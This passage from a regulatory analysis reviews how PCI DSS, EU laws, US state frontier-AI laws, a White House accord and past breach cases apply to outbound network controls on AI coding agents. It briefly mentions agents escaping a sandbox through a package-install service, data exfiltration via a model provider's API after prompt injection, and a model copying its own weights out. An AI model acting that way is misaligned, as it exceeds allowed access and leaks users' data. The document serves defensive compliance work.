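Small businesses aren't automatically exempt. The Secure Controls Framework, which maps security standards to one another, includes the same outbound rule under self-assessment questionnaire C. That questionnaire is for merchants whose payment software connects to the internet but who don't store card data electronically.

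Default-ask probably doesn't meet 1.3.2 if any developer can open a new destination by clicking "Yes". The standard also requires organisations to approve and manage changes to network rules, and a click during a coding session is a poor substitute for that process. A prompt sent to someone with authority over the firewall, with their decision recorded, would be more likely to comply.

An organisation may instead use the standard's "customised approach", designing its own control and proving that it meets a stated objective. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *PCI DSS Requirement*, the objective for this requirement is that unauthorised traffic cannot leave the card environment. The customised approach could suit a company that wants to filter an agent's uploads by account or content. Under the ordinary approach, an assessor could pass an allowlist containing the model provider's API, even though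 PromptArmor has shown that an attacker may be able to receive files through such an API.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires providers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must protect against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

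Under the Act, prompt injection arguably counts as a manipulated input, and exfiltration as a confidentiality attack. But the Act doesn't name outbound control. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider could use an allowlist as evidence of compliance or argue that other measures are enough.

Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, education or access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that fixes bugs in a shopping site usually wouldn't.

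None of this applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before the new date comes under the duties only if it is later substantially modified, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors change agents often, so many agents may lose this exemption sooner than conventional products would, depending on whether regulators count a new model or a new set of tools as a substantial modification.

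The delay affects only part of the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the general application date of 2 August 2026 stayed in place. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on with adequate cybersecurity.

The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail about that duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The code's security appendix, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for sandboxes around models to reduce the risk that a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. It also calls for testers to look frequently for gaps in network access management, as far as the risk warrants it.

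The appendix doesn't specify an allowlist of outside hosts. Its item on unauthorised network access covers who can get into the network, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and separate guest networks. A developer could build the recommended sandbox and still give it broad internet access. OpenAI's July breach is a good reason to read the item more strictly, because the agents got out through a service meant only for installing packages.

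### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts duties on manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software sold in the EU. It could therefore affect how vendors ship a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

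Those requirements appear in the Act's first annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. Manufacturers will have to ship products with a secure default configuration and limit the products' attack surface, including external interfaces. None of the requirements mentions outbound filtering, and the required level of security depends on the product's risks. A regulator might still ask why a coding agent ships with its network sandbox turned off. The vendor could answer that permission checks provide enough protection, and the annex alone wouldn't settle whether they do.

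Two other duties are relevant to agents. One is to minimise the product's negative effects on the availability of other people's services. This could cover an agent that floods a website with requests, but not one that submits a false form. The other is to disclose each vulnerability once it is fixed, with its severity and enough information for users to identify the affected product. Anthropic published the empty-allowlist flaw under the name of its sandbox runtime, with no separate entry for Claude Code, which might not satisfy that duty.

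NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, comes closer to setting a rule on outbound traffic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the directive's detailed requirements for digital providers, including cloud and data centre companies, managed service providers and online marketplaces. The regulation entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

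Point 3.2.3(a), which myctrl.tools reproduces, includes "relevant outbound and inbound network traffic" in a list of what providers should log where appropriate. On its own, this would help an investigator trace a leak but wouldn't prevent one. The regulation's section on network security also requires providers to configure controls to prevent network communication that their operations don't need, and to forbid or deactivate unneeded connections. This is very close to default-deny, and it covers an agent's traffic as much as any other program's.

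The *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how to meet these requirements, but it is only advisory. A provider may depart from its suggestions as long as it meets the regulation.

| EU rules | Duties in force in December 2026 | Duties still to come | Outbound traffic in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None under Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named |
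| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity | None specific to networks | Not named, though the voluntary code calls for sandboxes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports on exploited flaws and severe incidents | Secure design and defaults from December 2027 | Not named |
| NIS2 regulation for digital providers | Logging and network security | None specific to networks | Named for logging, and unneeded connections forbidden |

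### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three main US state laws on frontier AI regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. They impose no duties on a business that only uses an agent.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they keep insiders and outsiders from stealing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law contains no rule on outbound connections.

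SB 53 can nevertheless make a developer's own rule enforceable, because California can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer doesn't follow its published framework. If OpenAI wrote its ban on live internet access during frontier training into its framework and then broke the ban, the state could seek a penalty for that breach alone. This gives developers a reason to keep such specific promises out of their frameworks.

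New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

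The reporting, publication and audit duties in these two laws don't require network controls either. The Illinois audits may matter most, because an outsider will have to examine what a company does as well as what it publishes. But the auditor may not have much to check if the company has promised little about network access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The companies run internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the arrangement. Microsoft, which makes Foundry and owns GitHub, did not sign.

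The companies agreed to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This commitment applies directly to agents that reach outside systems, but the accord doesn't tell companies to meet it with an allowlist, a proxy or an offline environment. Access "in unintended ways" could also include misuse of a permitted website, which an outbound filter often can't prevent.

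The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the following deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
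| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the planned controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The January standards are internal, so the companies may well differ on network access. One could require a default-deny filter and a connection test before every evaluation, another could rely on monitoring, and both could meet the deadline. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet every commitment that has a date before anyone outside the company has tested its controls.

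President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Audits, settlements and lawsuits

Voluntary advice can still matter after a breach, when regulators and courts consider what a careful organisation would have done. In 2010, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's after intruders obtained data from about 130,000 payment cards. In its complaint, the FTC listed the chain's failure to monitor and filter outbound traffic, measures that could have blocked the export of personal information.

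The FTC relied on its general power over unfair business practices, so it didn't need a law that specifically required an outbound filter. The settlement required the chain to run a security programme and undergo independent audits every two years for ten years. The settlement is a weaker precedent than a court judgment, and the missing filter was only one of several alleged failures. But the case shows that a regulator has treated this omission as part of a legal violation.

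Private claims are less certain. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed banks to pursue a negligence claim against the retailer Target over its 2013 data breach. The banks alleged, among other things, that Target had disabled a security feature that would have prevented the harm. Target later settled with the banks, so the court never decided whether the company had been negligent.

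Neither case involved AI agents, but the Target ruling suggests that a company could have trouble defending itself if it turned off an agent's firewall for convenience and then lost customers' data. Plaintiffs could strengthen their case by citing published guidance to show that the danger was well known. The company might reply that the sources differ on human approval and that default-deny would have disrupted legitimate work. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh those arguments.

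A false statement about security can cost a government contractor money even without a breach. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in its contracts, including controls from SP 800-171. It had reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110, but an outside consultant later calculated −142. A contractor takes a similar risk if it reports deny-by-default as complete while its coding agents can reach any website.

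Numbered controls are easier to audit than general advice. An assessor can ask for the firewall settings behind PCI DSS 1.3.2 and record a failure if unnecessary traffic gets out. It would be much harder to fail a company on the joint guidance's advice about "network egress", because the company decides where an error would have serious consequences. However, an organisation that follows the agencies' advice to manage agents within its existing security frameworks brings those agents under whatever numbered controls it already has to meet.

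### The same agent in two companies

Suppose two US companies deploy the coding agent described earlier, which needs to reach one package registry and its model provider's API. The first sells cloud-based case-management software to a federal agency and runs the agent inside that service. The service has FedRAMP authorisation at the moderate level. The second company is a furniture shop whose payment provider collects all card details on the provider's own page.

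The federal supplier must:

1. Add the agent to the documentation of the authorised system, assess how it changes the system's security, and report the change if FedRAMP's rules require it.
2. Deny outbound traffic by default at the boundaries it has designated, and permit only essential and approved connections.
3. Send the designated traffic through an authenticated proxy, and record a reason and a duration for each exception to its traffic policy.
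4. Make sure the model provider's service has suitable federal authorisation before the agent sends it the agency's data.
5. Give the independent assessor evidence that these controls work.

The moderate baseline doesn't require the supplier to run exfiltration tests, ask a person about each connection, or draw a separate boundary around the agent. If developers also use the agent on laptops outside the authorised system, without federal data, the baseline's controls may not cover that use.

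None of the rules above specifically requires the furniture shop to restrict its agent's outbound traffic. The shop does have more general duties:

- It must protect customers' personal information with reasonable security, under the FTC's general powers and the laws of many states.
- It must keep the security promises it has made to customers, for example in its privacy policy.
- It must follow the terms of its contracts, including those with the agent's vendor and the payment provider.

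An allowlist with two entries would be an easy way to help meet the first of these duties, but the shop could choose other measures or keep the agent's default settings. The shop would have to defend that choice only if something went wrong.

The shop would lose much of this freedom if it started processing card payments on the server where the agent runs. PCI DSS 1.3.2 would then apply to that server, and the shop would have to block all unnecessary outbound connections, whatever the agent vendor's default settings were.
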